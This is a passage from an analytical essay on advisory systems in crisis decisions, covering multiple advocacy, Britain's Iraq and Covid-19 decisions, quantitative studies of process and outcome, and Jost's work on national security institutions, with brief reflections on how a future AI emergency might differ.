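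The two decisions were also connected. Eisenhower stayed out of the war in 1954, but after the Geneva conference divided Vietnam that year, he committed the United States to building up the anti-Communist South. That commitment helped create the obligation Johnson felt in 1965.

Comparing two of Eisenhower's own decisions avoids some of these differences. Wilt describes how a small, secret circle managed U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union without informing the NSC. Allen Dulles and Richard Bissell of the CIA pressed for one more flight before a summit in Paris, and Eisenhower agreed. The Soviet Union shot the plane down on 1 May 1960 and captured the pilot, and the summit collapsed. Eisenhower was the same cautious president who had stayed out of Indochina, but this time he had no council debate to help him. One case proves little, especially since he could hardly have discussed such a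 secret in a large meeting.

### George's system of managed debate

Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford, thought presidents could use the quarrels between their departments. Under multiple advocacy, as he defined it, the president makes sure that the interesting options have advocates, evens out the resources those advocates need, and corrects faults in the process before they affect the choice. The president listens to the argument like a magistrate and then decides, without a vote or any need for the advocates to compromise.

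The system depends on three conditions:

1. **Balanced resources.** No side should have a great advantage in influence, expertise, information, analytical staff or skill at persuasion. Influence includes access to the president, but also responsibility for carrying out the policy and allies in Congress or the press. Ball had access in 1965, while McNamara had access and the whole Pentagon.
2. **The leader's attention.** The president has to follow the debate and intervene to keep it fair.
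3. **Time.** The advocates need enough of it to answer each other.

The last condition is hardest to meet when good debate matters most, and George accepted that crises strain his system. *The Theory and Practice of Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Renshon and Renshon, 2008) describes an experiment in which two groups had the same amount of time for a task. The group told that it would have to hurry came up with fewer alternatives and thought less about the consequences. So a president who believes a deadline is near may consider fewer options even if the belief is wrong.

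He studied American decisions about commitment, intervention and escalation and identified nine ways in which advice goes wrong:

1. The president and his advisers agree too readily on what the problem is and how to respond.
2. Advisers disagree, but their disagreements do not cover the full range of options.
3. Nobody argues for an unpopular option.
4. Advisers settle their differences out of the president's sight and bring him a unanimous recommendation.
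5. Advisers agree privately that the president must face a hard decision, but nobody tells him.
6. The president depends on a single channel of information.
7. Only the supporters of a plan have examined its key assumptions.
8. The president hears an objection to a course he prefers but does not have a qualified group look into it.
9. The president relies on a consensus without asking how firm it is, how his advisers reached it or whether it is justified.

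Several of these faults can occur in a system that appears to work well. In November 1964 a group of officials from several departments gave Johnson's senior advisers three options for Vietnam: carry on as before, bomb the North hard and quickly, or bomb it gradually. They did not include withdrawal. Former officials also complained about "straw man" options, which drafters include only so that the president will reject them.

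Advisers who see trouble coming can stay silent, as they did over Korea in November 1950. Secretary of State Dean Acheson and his colleagues feared that General Douglas MacArthur's advance would bring China into the war. They considered changing his orders but did not act. Then the Chinese troops broke off contact, and the advisers' worry faded. On 21 November Acheson told his staff that the orders should stand until MacArthur had tried his offensive. China attacked in force a few days later.

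Relying on one channel of information was a problem in the Dominican Republic in April 1965. Washington sent an envoy, John Bartlow Martin, to provide a separate account of the fighting, but only after Johnson had decided to intervene.

### The custodian

George gave the job of noticing these faults to the special assistant for national security affairs. This "custodian-manager" would strengthen the weaker advocates, bring in people to argue for unpopular options and open new channels of information. The custodian would also arrange independent checks on the assumptions behind a plan and watch for the nine malfunctions.

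George listed four roles that the custodian should not also hold:

- **Policy adviser to the president.** A custodian with a favourite option has a reason to let its rivals arrive badly prepared.
- **Public spokesman for existing policy.** It is awkward to defend a policy in public and invite attacks on it in private.
- **Watchdog of the president's personal power.** Guarding the president's political interests can mean discouraging a debate that would embarrass him.
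- **Implementer of decisions already taken.** People who carry out a policy are poorly placed to judge reports that it is failing.

Bundy's career shows how hard it is for an adviser to separate running a debate from taking a side in it. In 1964 he intervened against officials who were pressing Johnson to support a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. In one account he was protecting the president's freedom to choose, and in others he was a concealed opponent of the fleet who had waited for the right time to act. He also recommended the sustained bombing of North Vietnam, so in early 1965 the official best placed to secure a fair hearing for Ball was arguing against him.

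### Destler's objections

The American Political Science Review (1972) published George's article with a critical comment by I. M. Destler, a specialist on foreign policy organisation, and a rejoinder by George. In *Multiple Advocacy*, Destler (1972) objected that George had defined the custodian's role carefully but paid very little attention to how a custodian would get the leverage to perform it. Cutler was George's model of a special assistant with a limited role, but Destler thought he had much less influence than a custodian would need. An assistant's power comes largely from the president's confidence, and presidents tend to confide in people whose opinions they want. A custodian who offers no opinions may therefore lack the standing to make a defense secretary share his figures.

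Destler also doubted that a president can judge arguments apart from the people who make them. He quoted Sorensen's observation that a president choosing between conflicting advice is also choosing between advisers. The president will listen more closely to the person who must carry out the decision and will hesitate to overrule a cabinet officer who has staked his prestige on it. This gave McNamara an advantage over Ball that a custodian could not easily have removed.

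Carrying out decisions is another difficulty. Henry Kissinger complained that he spent considerable time making sure officials followed presidential orders in the spirit intended. If a custodian stays out of this work, someone else will do it, probably the departments that lost the argument.

Advocates may also bargain instead of arguing, trading concessions until they have a proposal everyone can accept. Henry Rowen, a defence analyst, had warned that the departments with the most bargaining power do not necessarily have the best information. George's answer was that a capable analytical staff reporting directly to the president could check the advocates' claims and limit the deals between them. This seems right, though it makes the system more expensive and gives the president another group of advisers to manage.

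George's multiple advocacy had less to offer a president who dislikes open argument. Mitchell, in *Building Effective Advisory System*, points out that presidents choose advisory systems to suit how they process information, deal with conflict and keep control. Prescribing multiple advocacy assumes that they can adapt to a system that may not fit them. Eisenhower was comfortable presiding over a disagreement, while Johnson preferred to confer with three people over lunch.

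George and Stern reviewed the research in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002), thirty years after the exchange with Destler. They concluded that practices associated with multiple advocacy had improved decisions and uncovered avoidable errors, but that governments had applied the system unevenly, which makes it difficult to evaluate. Multiple advocacy was George's own idea, so the favourable conclusion deserves some caution.

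In *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, Moens tested George's system of multiple advocacy on four foreign policy issues from Jimmy Carter's first two years as president, when the White House came close to following it. Moens found its principles sound but the custodian's role too narrow. When Carter's advisers held similar views, a fair debate among them did not produce a range of options, and the national security adviser could help by joining it. Moens therefore wanted presidents to appoint advisers who disagree with one another.

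A later case also counts against a strict separation of roles. *The Role of the National Security Advisor and the 2006 Iraq Strategy* (2014) found that Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser, acted as an honest broker and also promoted new policy ideas during the 2006 review of Iraq strategy, and that his brokering improved the process.

The office has since moved far from George's design. The White House Transition Project's *National Security Advisor* (2024) lists giving the president personal advice among the adviser's responsibilities, along with being the focal channel for information in a crisis. Destler himself came to accept combining the two roles. *In the Shadow of the Oval Office* (Daalder and Destler, 2009) says that national security advisers must give the president confidential advice while earning a reputation among their colleagues as honest brokers. But a cabinet secretary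 who loses an argument cannot know what the adviser told the president in private. Moens traced the breakdown of Carter's system to his national security adviser, who stopped protecting the free flow of information and open participation among the advisers.

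## Britain's decisions on Iraq in 2003 and on Covid-19 in 2020

A British prime minister formally has less freedom than an American president. By convention the Cabinet, about two dozen senior ministers, makes the government's most important decisions together and shares responsibility for them. In March 2003 the Cabinet endorsed Tony Blair's decision to join the American invasion of Iraq. In March 2020 Boris Johnson's government ordered people to stay at home to slow the spread of Covid-19. Public inquiries later questioned the participants in both decisions and published many of their papers. In each case they found that a much smaller group had largely made the decision.

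### Iraq without a committee

Cabinet committees normally do the detailed work on a difficult policy. They discuss written papers, hear from military chiefs or scientists, and report to the full Cabinet. Blair's government had used this system before. The Iraq Inquiry, chaired by Sir John Chilcot, reported in 2016 that the Cabinet secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, attended 21 ministerial discussions of Iraq in the year around the December 1998 bombing of the country. But the committee for defence and overseas policy last met on Iraq in March 1999, four years before the invasion.

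Blair settled most questions with one minister at a time, or with Foreign Secretary Jack Straw, Defence Secretary Geoff Hoon and a few officials, intelligence chiefs and military officers. Only some of these meetings had minutes. On 28 July 2002 he wrote to President George W. Bush, "I will be with you, whatever". The note set out the British position at length, but only officials in Blair's own office saw it before he sent it. Straw got a copy afterwards, but Hoon did not.

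Iraq appears in the minutes of 26 Cabinet meetings between 28 February 2002 and 17 March 2003, but the inquiry counted substantive discussions at only five. Despite Blair's promises, ministers had no substantive discussion of the military options before 17 March, three days before the invasion.

The Chilcot inquiry identified eleven points at which a group of ministers should have met to consider advice agreed between departments. One was the decision in October 2002 to offer the Americans ground forces for planning purposes. Another came at the end of February 2003, when United Nations inspectors had found no evidence of the weapons that were the main reason for going to war.

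Lord Butler, a former Cabinet secretary, had reviewed the intelligence on those weapons in 2004. He warned that the "informality and circumscribed character" of the government's procedures left less room for collective judgement, which mattered more because hard facts were scarce. He found that officials had written excellent papers, but that neither the Cabinet nor a committee had discussed them. The staff who should have organised such discussions were also stretched. *Chilcot Iraq War Report Extracts* (2016) includes evidence that the Treasury kept the Cabinet secretariat on "a very tight leash".

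### Late legal advice and untested intelligence

The attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, had to say whether the invasion would be lawful. In November 2002, UN Security Council resolution 1441 had given Iraq a final opportunity to disarm. Lawyers disagreed about whether the resolution also revived an earlier authorisation to use force or the council had to decide again.

In December officials formally asked Goldsmith for advice but told him not to give it yet. On 14 January 2003 he gave Blair a draft and, as instructed, did not send it to Straw or Hoon. He attended Cabinet two days later, but nobody discussed his views.

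In his formal advice, dated 7 March, Goldsmith wrote that there was a "reasonable case" for war without a second resolution, but that a court might well disagree and that getting the resolution was the safest course. Gordon Brown, the chancellor, and Clare Short, the international development secretary, did not see this advice. The head of the armed forces and the government's senior lawyer wanted a plainer answer. By 13 March Goldsmith had decided that, on balance, war would be lawful, provided there was strong evidence that Iraq had failed to comply.

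His office then asked Blair to confirm that Iraq had failed to comply. Blair's private secretary replied the next day that this was the prime minister's "unequivocal view", but Blair had not asked for advice on the evidence. Better Government Initiative's *The Chilcot Report* (2016) singles out this exchange because the legal case for war depended on it.

On 17 March the Cabinet received a short statement that the war was lawful, without the arguments against that view. None of the ministers who had read the longer advice asked why Goldsmith's opinion had changed. The Iraq Inquiry accepted that the Cabinet was not misled but thought ministers should have known how uncertain the law was.

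The government also did not test the intelligence. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses secret information for ministers, had long believed that Saddam Hussein was hiding chemical and biological weapons. Neither the committee nor the policy officials examined the possibility that he had none left. When inspectors found very little, the committee kept its belief because it also assumed that Saddam was good at hiding weapons. Robin Cook, a former foreign secretary, drew a different conclusion from the same information and resigned from the Cabinet. Chilcot thought that Cook or Brown could have provided some challenge if either had been in the inner group.

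Participants have defended how they worked. Lord Turnbull, then Cabinet secretary, called the inner group "a professional forum" and denied that Blair had governed with cronies from a sofa. Hoon believed that Blair kept key decisions out of Cabinet because he feared leaks. Blair told the inquiry that ministers had discussed Iraq "again and again and again" and that most of them agreed with him.

Blair is probably right that he would have won a vote, but most of the ministers who agreed with him had not seen the full legal argument. He wrote in his memoirs that he knew he would be with the United States in the end, so a committee might not have changed his mind about joining the war. It would have had a better chance of improving the plans for governing Iraq afterwards, which the Chilcot inquiry found deficient.

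The two inquiries and their aftermath produced several remedies:

- **Formal small groups.** After Butler's review, Blair agreed that any future small group working on military plans and diplomacy would operate as a Cabinet committee.
- **Independent intelligence assessment.** Butler wanted the Joint Intelligence Committee's chairman to be someone senior and demonstrably beyond political influence.
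- **The National Security Council.** David Cameron created it in 2010 as a Cabinet committee under the prime minister, with a national security adviser to organise its work. Intelligence and military chiefs attend alongside ministers.
- **Regular ministerial meetings.** Chilcot wanted a group of ministers to meet regularly on any large or controversial military deployment.

Such meetings let ministers challenge the prime minister. They also give each department a chance to brief its own minister, as the Institute for Government's *Chilcot report* points out. But a council cannot stop a prime minister from deciding before it meets. Seven years after Cameron's reform, a House of Commons committee (PACAC) was still dissatisfied and published *Lessons still to be learned from the Chilcot Inquiry* (2017).

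### What ministers asked SAGE

Unlike the decisions on Iraq, those on Covid-19 drew on regular expert meetings with circulated minutes. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which has no permanent members, advises ministers in civil emergencies. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, convened its first meeting on the new virus on 22 January 2020 and chaired it with Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England.

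In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the Covid-19 inquiry's report on political decision-making, Hallett (2025) judged SAGE's advice to be of high quality. Many of the faults lay in the questions put to SAGE, which came mainly from the secretariat of COBR, the government's emergency committee. Some were vague, and others called for more detailed modelling than the evidence could support.

Ministers also failed to tell the scientists clearly what they wanted to achieve or which measures they would not consider. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, told the inquiry that he had not been sure a lockdown was politically acceptable, so his group spent less time on it in early March than it should have. As a result, ministers lacked a detailed analysis of lockdown, which they adopted within weeks. Alexander George had described a similar fault, in which nobody argues for an unpopular option.

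SAGE advised only on science, so it did not weigh infections against lost schooling or jobs. In November 2020 Simon Case, the Cabinet secretary, asked for estimates of the second lockdown's wider effects on health and society. A Cabinet Office taskforce began presenting health, economic and social effects together from about January 2021, nearly a year after SAGE first met about Covid-19.

The government had also wasted time before March. *Covid Inquiry* (Dunton, 2025) reports the finding that February was a "lost month", although ministers already had a worst-case estimate that up to 80 per cent of the population could catch the virus. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, the health department had given misleading assurances about Britain's readiness, and there were too few tests to show how far the virus had spread.

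### One agreed view

SAGE's official written output was its minutes, which set out a single agreed view. A review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic had recommended this approach. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling group, estimated that reaching agreement delayed advice by two days at most. The more serious problem was that the minutes left out minority opinions. They also gave levels of confidence only occasionally. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist in the modelling group, thought that a single view gave ministers too few options and steered them towards one course of action.

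Vallance and Whitty described the range of opinion when they briefed the prime minister, but this helped only the people present. Officials could listen to SAGE's debates, though Hallett doubts that they generally felt able to question the minutes. Little information came back to the scientists. James Rubin, who chaired the behavioural scientists, said their advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole". Vallance and Whitty did not tell the scientists what ministers had said in private, because they wanted to protect SAGE from political pressure.

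Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, defended giving the prime minister a single scientific view. If advisers offered several, he argued, the prime minister would ask which one to believe, and the decision would then rest on one person's judgement. According to a submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), scientists could also reach a consensus without suppressing dissent, and many of them described robust debates. Hallett concluded that, on balance, the method had worked.

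Van-Tam's argument is convincing for scientific questions, because a prime minister cannot settle a dispute about transmission rates. It is less convincing for policy, because a prime minister can choose between a lockdown and milder measures if advisers set out the likely effects of each. Hallett therefore recommends that future minutes state the group's confidence and explain the main uncertainties, and that advisers offer a range of options.

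The single view also made it easier for ministers to present their own choices as scientific findings. They used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Alex Thomas, an expert witness on government, told the inquiry that the phrase served as a "shield" for unpopular decisions.

### Deciding while infections double

An epidemic grows exponentially when infections multiply by the same factor in each equal period. If they double every *d* days, after *t* days they have multiplied by 2^(*t*/*d*). Waiting a week therefore multiplies infections by about 2.2 if the doubling time is six days, and by about 5 if it is three. An adviser who thinks the virus is spreading more slowly than it is will greatly underestimate how much infections will grow during a delay.

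Late data make the mistake harder to notice. Deaths from Covid-19 typically came about three weeks after infection. If infections keep doubling every three days, they double seven times in that period, so by the time patients die, the rate of new infections is 128 times what it was when they caught the virus.

Key advisers admitted to the inquiry that they had underestimated how fast the virus was spreading, the BBC reported. Until mid-March they hoped that restrictions short of a lockdown would produce a manageable wave over the summer. Vallance later said they had been "wrong" to think they could control the virus so precisely.

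In July 2020, four months after the first lockdown began, Vallance wrote in his private notes that Johnson had struggled with doubling times and "just couldn't get it". Vallance did not think Johnson was necessarily unusual in this. Other ministers also confused scenarios, which show what would happen under given assumptions, with forecasts of what will happen.

### The weekend of 14 March

By 13 March it was clear that Britain had several times more cases than earlier estimates suggested. According to the BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*, around then one insider wrote "WE ARE NOT READY" in his notepad, and another crossed out the last two words and wrote an expletive.

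Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, spent that weekend in meetings with him and a few staff. A photograph from Saturday 14 March shows Cummings with the data scientist Ben Warner beside a whiteboard in the prime minister's office. Cummings said that private secretaries, the director of communications and Marc Warner, head of the AI company Faculty, were also there. He did not name Vallance, Whitty or any minister except Johnson.

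In his witness statement (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023), Cummings called the original policy "Plan A: single wave, herd immunity by September". Herd immunity means enough people are immune to stop the virus spreading widely. He presented himself as having persuaded Johnson to change course. On 16 March Johnson asked people to avoid unnecessary contact and travel. He announced the lockdown on 23 March, days after most other European countries had imposed theirs (Associated Press, 2025).

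Cummings's access probably sped up the change. But the scientists' estimates were worsening in the same few days, and the fullest account of how he persuaded Johnson is his own. He had also gathered the kind of small, informal group that Butler and Chilcot criticised. Such a group can correct a slow formal system when its members are right, but ministers and scientists outside it have little chance to point out its mistakes.

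The same way of working did harm later, during the Covid-19 pandemic. Markson's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reports the inquiry's finding that a toxic and chaotic culture, which it blamed mainly on Cummings and Johnson, made advice and decisions worse. The inquiry also found that the Cabinet was largely sidelined, according to East Devon Watch's summary, *Covid Inquiry* (2025).

### The cost of a week

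Hallett said in *Module 2 Report*, her statement on publication, that by 23 March the government's own failures had left it with "no choice" but to impose a lockdown. She estimated that a lockdown a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48 per cent, or about 23,000.

In February 2026 the statistics regulator objected that the inquiry's executive summary said modelling had "established" this estimate. The inquiry's secretary conceded in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the word was "too definitive". The full report says only that an earlier lockdown could have had this effect. He stood by the finding that the lockdown came too late, because that finding rested on all the evidence and not on one model.

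*Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that two academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, went further and accused the inquiry of presenting speculation as fact. Heneghan was not a neutral critic, since he was among the dissenting scientists Johnson consulted before the second lockdown.

The figure is smaller than simple exponential growth would suggest. A 48 per cent cut in deaths means that the week's delay multiplied them by about 1.9 (1/0.52), whereas infections that double every three days grow about fivefold in a week. One likely reason is that people were already staying at home more after 16 March. The regulator said it had confirmed with Neil Ferguson, who gave the inquiry the figure, that the model took these voluntary restrictions into account.

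Other critics doubt that Britain should have locked down at all. UnHerd (2025) complained that the inquiry ignored studies in which the costs of lockdown far exceeded the benefits. A witness to the inquiry reported in allAfrica's *Inquiry Says Covid Lockdowns Could Have Been Avoided* hearing surprisingly little evidence about how Britain could have managed without a lockdown. These critics disagree with Hallett about what Johnson should have decided, but the preparation was poor on either view, because in early March he had no proper comparison of a lockdown with the alternatives that included the costs of each.

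Michael Gove, a senior minister during the pandemic, apologised for mistakes in response to the inquiry but defended the culture in Johnson's office, according to Newswav's *Covid inquiry latest*. The BBC reported a dismissive reply, apparently from Cummings, that if the inquiry credited him with getting anything right, it had "probably got this wrong too". In March 2026 the UK government, by then led by a different party, accepted that its predecessors had failed to turn scientific advice into policy properly and said that it had changed its crisis structures.

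### How an AI emergency would differ

An AI emergency could also grow exponentially, and much faster than Covid-19 did. If an AI system were spreading malicious software and the number of infected computers doubled every six hours, that number would grow 256-fold in the two days that SAGE sometimes needed to agree its advice. Covid-19 infections, which doubled every three days, grew only about 1.6-fold in the same time. Advisers would have to give provisional views within hours, say how confident they were, and correct themselves as they learned more.

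In an AI emergency, ministers would again depend on a few people to explain technical evidence, and the first reports would probably be as incomplete as Britain's early Covid-19 case counts. Hallett wants governments to prepare a short course on scientific modelling for ministers to take when an emergency begins, but ministers would need to take it before an AI emergency began.

SAGE relied largely on academics and government scientists, who could check one another's models and, unlike an AI company, had no product to protect. An AI emergency may also involve attackers who, unlike a virus, can change what they do when the government announces a policy.

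The first response to an AI emergency might be easier to reverse than a lockdown, though. A lockdown closes schools and businesses across a whole country, so ministers had good reason to want strong evidence before ordering one. Suspending a single AI model for two days would usually be far less disruptive, unless hospitals or banks had come to depend on it. A prime minister could reasonably order a suspension on weaker evidence than Johnson had in March 2020, but might first have to persuade an American company to cooperate.

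## Whether better process leads to better outcomes

Researchers cannot separate the effect of a leader's advisory system from the effects of the leader's experience and circumstances by studying a single case. Several have therefore compared many crises to see whether leaders who prepare their decisions well also get better results.

### Nineteen American crises

Irving Janis had built his theory of groupthink on a handful of cases, and he later helped to run the statistical test that others built on. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, examined 19 crises that American presidents faced between 1945 and 1975. They looked for seven defects in how each president and his advisers reached a decision:

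1. They considered too few alternatives.
2. They considered too few of their own objectives.
3. They did not examine the risks of the option they preferred.
4. They never went back to options they had rejected early on.
5. They searched poorly for information.
6. They gave more weight to information that suited them.
7. They made no plans for what to do if things went wrong.

Outside experts rated how each crisis had affected America's vital interests and the level of international conflict. Decisions with many defects tended to do more harm to American interests and were more likely to increase conflict.

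With only 19 cases, a few counting mistakes could change the result. In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, Welch (1989) checked the best documented case, the Cuban missile crisis, and found that Herek, Janis and Huth had relied on sources that newer evidence showed to be incomplete. He also questioned their conclusions and their criteria for a good process. They replied in the same journal that year with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1989), an article on that crisis alone.

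Welch's point about sources is hard to dismiss. The White House tapes have since shown how badly Robert Kennedy's memoir misreports the meetings, and most of the other 18 crises have thinner records. Hindsight further distorts participants' accounts, because they tend to remember a searching debate after a success and warnings their colleagues ignored after a failure. Researchers who count procedural defects from such accounts will find a link between process and outcome even where none exists.

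Some well-prepared decisions end badly. In a 1992 reanalysis of historical cases, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues found many more signs of vigilance than of groupthink in the planning of the 1980 mission to rescue American hostages from Iran. The mission failed, and eight servicemen died.

### Later tests on American presidents

In *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow identified five conditions that lead to errors in handling information: the group lacks traditions of impartial leadership and methodical procedure, and its members overestimate themselves, close their minds and press one another to agree.

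Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, then studied 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993. They defined each feature of the process, coded the cases from published case studies, and asked 21 foreign policy experts to rate the outcomes. They used regression, which estimates the link between one factor and the outcome while holding the other factors constant. The group's structure and handling of information were both significantly related to outcomes, for national interests and for the level of conflict. Stress and lack of time mattered very little.

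The finding about time is surprising, because Alexander George thought that managed debate needed plenty of time. If Schafer and Crichlow are right, a well-organised group can decide well in a hurry, which would be encouraging for an AI emergency. But their cases were diplomatic and military crises, and in most of them the president probably had days or weeks to decide. They are weak evidence about decisions that have to be made within hours.

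In *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*, Schafer and Crichlow later extended the work to 39 cases under nine administrations and also examined the leaders' personalities. They again concluded that the process significantly affects the outcome.

Keller, Yang and James (2022), in *Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises*, coded every American crisis in a standard international data set, which avoided the problem of choosing cases. Even after allowing for circumstances that a president cannot control, such as the difference in power between the two sides, they found that the advisory structure, the president's traits and domestic politics influenced how severely the United States used violence and how central violence was to its response. Violence is easier to measure than success, but a less violent policy is not always better. The study is therefore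 good evidence that advisory systems affect what presidents do, but weaker evidence about whether presidents choose well.

### Integrated, siloed and fragmented systems

All these studies concern one country. In *Bureaucracies at War*, Tyler Jost, a political scientist at Brown University, compares countries across the world to find out why some leaders misjudge their chances in a crisis more often than others. He calculates that since the Second World War, states have failed to achieve their goals in more than half of the crises they started.

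Jost's answer is national security institutions, by which he means the formal and informal rules for how diplomats, military officers and intelligence officials deal with the leader and with one another. The effect of having a national security council depends on who belongs to it and whether its members can see each other's information. Jost concentrates on three types of system.

| System | What officials can do | What the leader receives | Example |
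|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | Reach the leader and check one another's information | More information, already tested by rival departments | India after it created a National Security Council in the late 1990s |
| Siloed | Reach the leader, but not see what other departments know | Plenty of reports that nobody else has checked | Pakistan in the 1990s |
| Fragmented | Seldom reach the leader | Little information, much of it repeating the leader's own views | The Soviet Union during much of Nikita Khrushchev's rule |

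In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, approved the army's plan to seize the Kargil heights in Kashmir from India. He did not expect a strong diplomatic reaction from other countries. Pakistan's diplomats knew to expect one, but parts of the government worked in isolation from each other, so the diplomats had no regular way to challenge the plan before Sharif approved it.

Fragmented systems also change what officials try to find out. In the ChinaTalk interview *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, Jost says that officials with little access try to work out what the leader thinks and then look for evidence to confirm it. If they cannot, they write reports so bland that nobody can blame them later. A perfectly rational leader would discount such reports, but Jost thinks most people enjoy good news too much to do so.

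A closed system can also distort what a government tells other countries. *Lost in Transmission* (Casler and Jost, 2025) examines India's negotiations with China in 1962, before India reformed its institutions, and with Pakistan in 1965, after the reforms. Casler and Jost argue that when leaders and officials share little information, diplomats are more likely to send messages that differ from what the leader meant.

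Jost tested his theory on 152 countries between 1946 and 2015. An earlier version of the data, in *Decision by Design* (Jost 2018), covered 857 councils and committees and 5,339 leaders, ministers and senior intelligence advisers. Countries with integrated systems were significantly less likely to start crises in which they failed to achieve their main objectives. This evidence is less open to hindsight bias than a count of defects, because a researcher can record who sat on a committee without judging how good the discussion was.

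The political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro reviewed the book in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2025). She thinks the book's biggest statistical contribution is the finding that these institutions predict a country's performance in crises better than whether it is a democracy does.

### Why leaders choose worse advice

According to Jost, some leaders avoid integrated systems, even if those systems work better, because well-informed officials are also politically dangerous. They can leak, oppose the leader in public or, in some countries, stage a coup. Leaders who fear their officials therefore keep them apart or shut them out, and accept worse information as a result.

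These leaders tend to choose a siloed system when they face serious foreign threats, because they cannot do without the officials' knowledge. They are more likely to choose a fragmented system when their survival depends on domestic issues, because they have less use for advice on foreign policy.

Lyndon Johnson feared his officials and cared most about his domestic programme, which Jost considers the worst combination. Before the bombing of North Vietnam began, repeated war games had forecast that it would not stop the North from supporting the insurgency, but Johnson's small circle limited the effect of such information. Leslie Gelb would have replied that Johnson already knew the odds were poor.

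Jost found that nearly two in five leaders since 1946 had changed their country's system from one type to another. Most of these leaders did so years after taking office, and more than a third did it more than once. The changes are therefore hard to explain by personality alone, since a leader's personality seldom changes much in office.

Mastro thinks Donald Trump fits the theory because he concentrates on domestic politics and has weakened a bureaucracy he distrusts. In the ChinaTalk interview, Jost saw signs of a siloed system in Trump's first term. He thought it was too early to judge the second, but he called the dismantling of the foreign aid agency USAID a warning sign.

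### China's crises from 1949 to 2012

China is a useful test because its advisory system changed several times while the Communist Party stayed in power. Jost (2023) concluded in *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China’s International Crises* that national security institutions help explain most of the country's miscalculations in crises between 1949 and 2012.

In the spring of 1962 Mao Zedong learned that Chiang Kai-shek, who ruled Taiwan, was preparing to invade the mainland. Mao's advisory system was still fairly integrated, and he consulted both diplomats and generals. The diplomats suspected that Chiang was acting without American support. China mobilised troops openly but also asked the American ambassador in Warsaw whether the United States backed an invasion. The ambassador replied, with Kennedy's personal approval, that it did not, and Mao launched no attack.

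By 1969 Mao had cut himself off from much of the foreign policy bureaucracy, first by narrowing his meetings and then through the Cultural Revolution, his campaign against officials he thought insufficiently revolutionary. That March Chinese troops ambushed Soviet forces on the border, because Mao expected a show of force to make the Soviet Union back down. Some Chinese diplomats quietly doubted that the Soviet threat was that serious. Instead of backing down, the Soviet Union escalated, and by the autumn it was making veiled nuclear threats.

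This comparison holds the leader constant, but other things had changed besides the system. In 1962 China was recovering from a famine that Mao's own economic policy had caused, which gave him a strong reason to avoid war whatever his diplomats told him.

### The EP-3 collision

On 1 April 2001, two Chinese fighters intercepted an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 100 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. One fighter collided with the EP-3 and crashed, killing its pilot, Wang Wei. The damaged American plane landed 26 minutes later at Lingshui, a military airfield on Hainan, and China detained its 24 crew members for 11 days.

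Almost everything China's leaders knew about the collision came from the military. The main Chinese witnesses were the other fighter pilot and the controllers who followed the flight on radar. In *Civil-Military Relations and the EP-3 Crisis*, Mulvenon thinks their reports probably passed through several levels of command to the Central Military Commission, the body that controls the armed forces, before any civilian leader saw them. Senior officers at each level could have made the account more favorable to the military. Chinese official media never mentioned a civilian going to Lingshui to investigate.

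The Chinese military said the American plane had suddenly veered into Wang's fighter and then landed without permission. The state news agency published this account the same day. American officials replied that the EP-3 was too slow and clumsy for such a manoeuvre and that Wang had flown too close. The American pilot said he had sent distress calls.

On 4 April President Jiang Zemin, relying on the military's account, demanded an apology, an explanation, compensation and an end to American surveillance flights. A government that suspected its own pilot could have asked for less. The demands left little room for compromise, because the United States did not accept that its crew had caused the crash.

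American officials expressed regret over the following days, and on 8 April Secretary of State Colin Powell said they were "sorry" that a life had been lost. Vice President Dick Cheney still insisted there was no need to apologise. On 11 April the American ambassador delivered a letter of regret, which Chinese media presented as an apology, and China announced that it would release the crew. The United States had agreed to none of the four demands. After the crew's return, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld showed video of Wang flying recklessly close to American aircraft on an earlier occasion.

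Jost treats the episode as a miscalculation by a siloed system, because the diplomats who had to negotiate could not check the military's account. Mulvenon's reconstruction supports this reading, but it relies on Chinese media and unnamed interviewees, and Mulvenon calls the question of whether the military lied "perhaps unanswerable".

Jiang also had political reasons to accept the military's story. He probably needed the generals' support to remain chairman of the Central Military Commission after the 2002 party congress, and much of the public was angry with the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001), Jiang and his diplomats took the lead in the crisis, and military leaders followed without using harsher language. Mulvenon disagrees about the language. He found conciliatory remarks in the civilian press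 that were almost absent from military statements. If Jiang was in charge and wanted to look firm, he might have made the same demands even after hearing both versions of events.

The case is better evidence about the information leaders receive than about outcomes. Within three days, Jiang publicly committed himself to an account that only one organisation, which had a stake in the matter, had been able to check. A prime minister would be in a similar position after an AI accident if the company responsible held all the logs.

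### What the comparisons cannot settle

Leaders choose whom they listen to, so a president who has already decided to fight may then narrow the circle of advisers. If the war goes badly, a researcher could mistake the narrow circle for a cause of the decision. *Foreign Policy Appointments* presents a mathematical model in which leaders choosing foreign policy officials anticipate the advice those officials will give in a crisis and how voters will judge the result.

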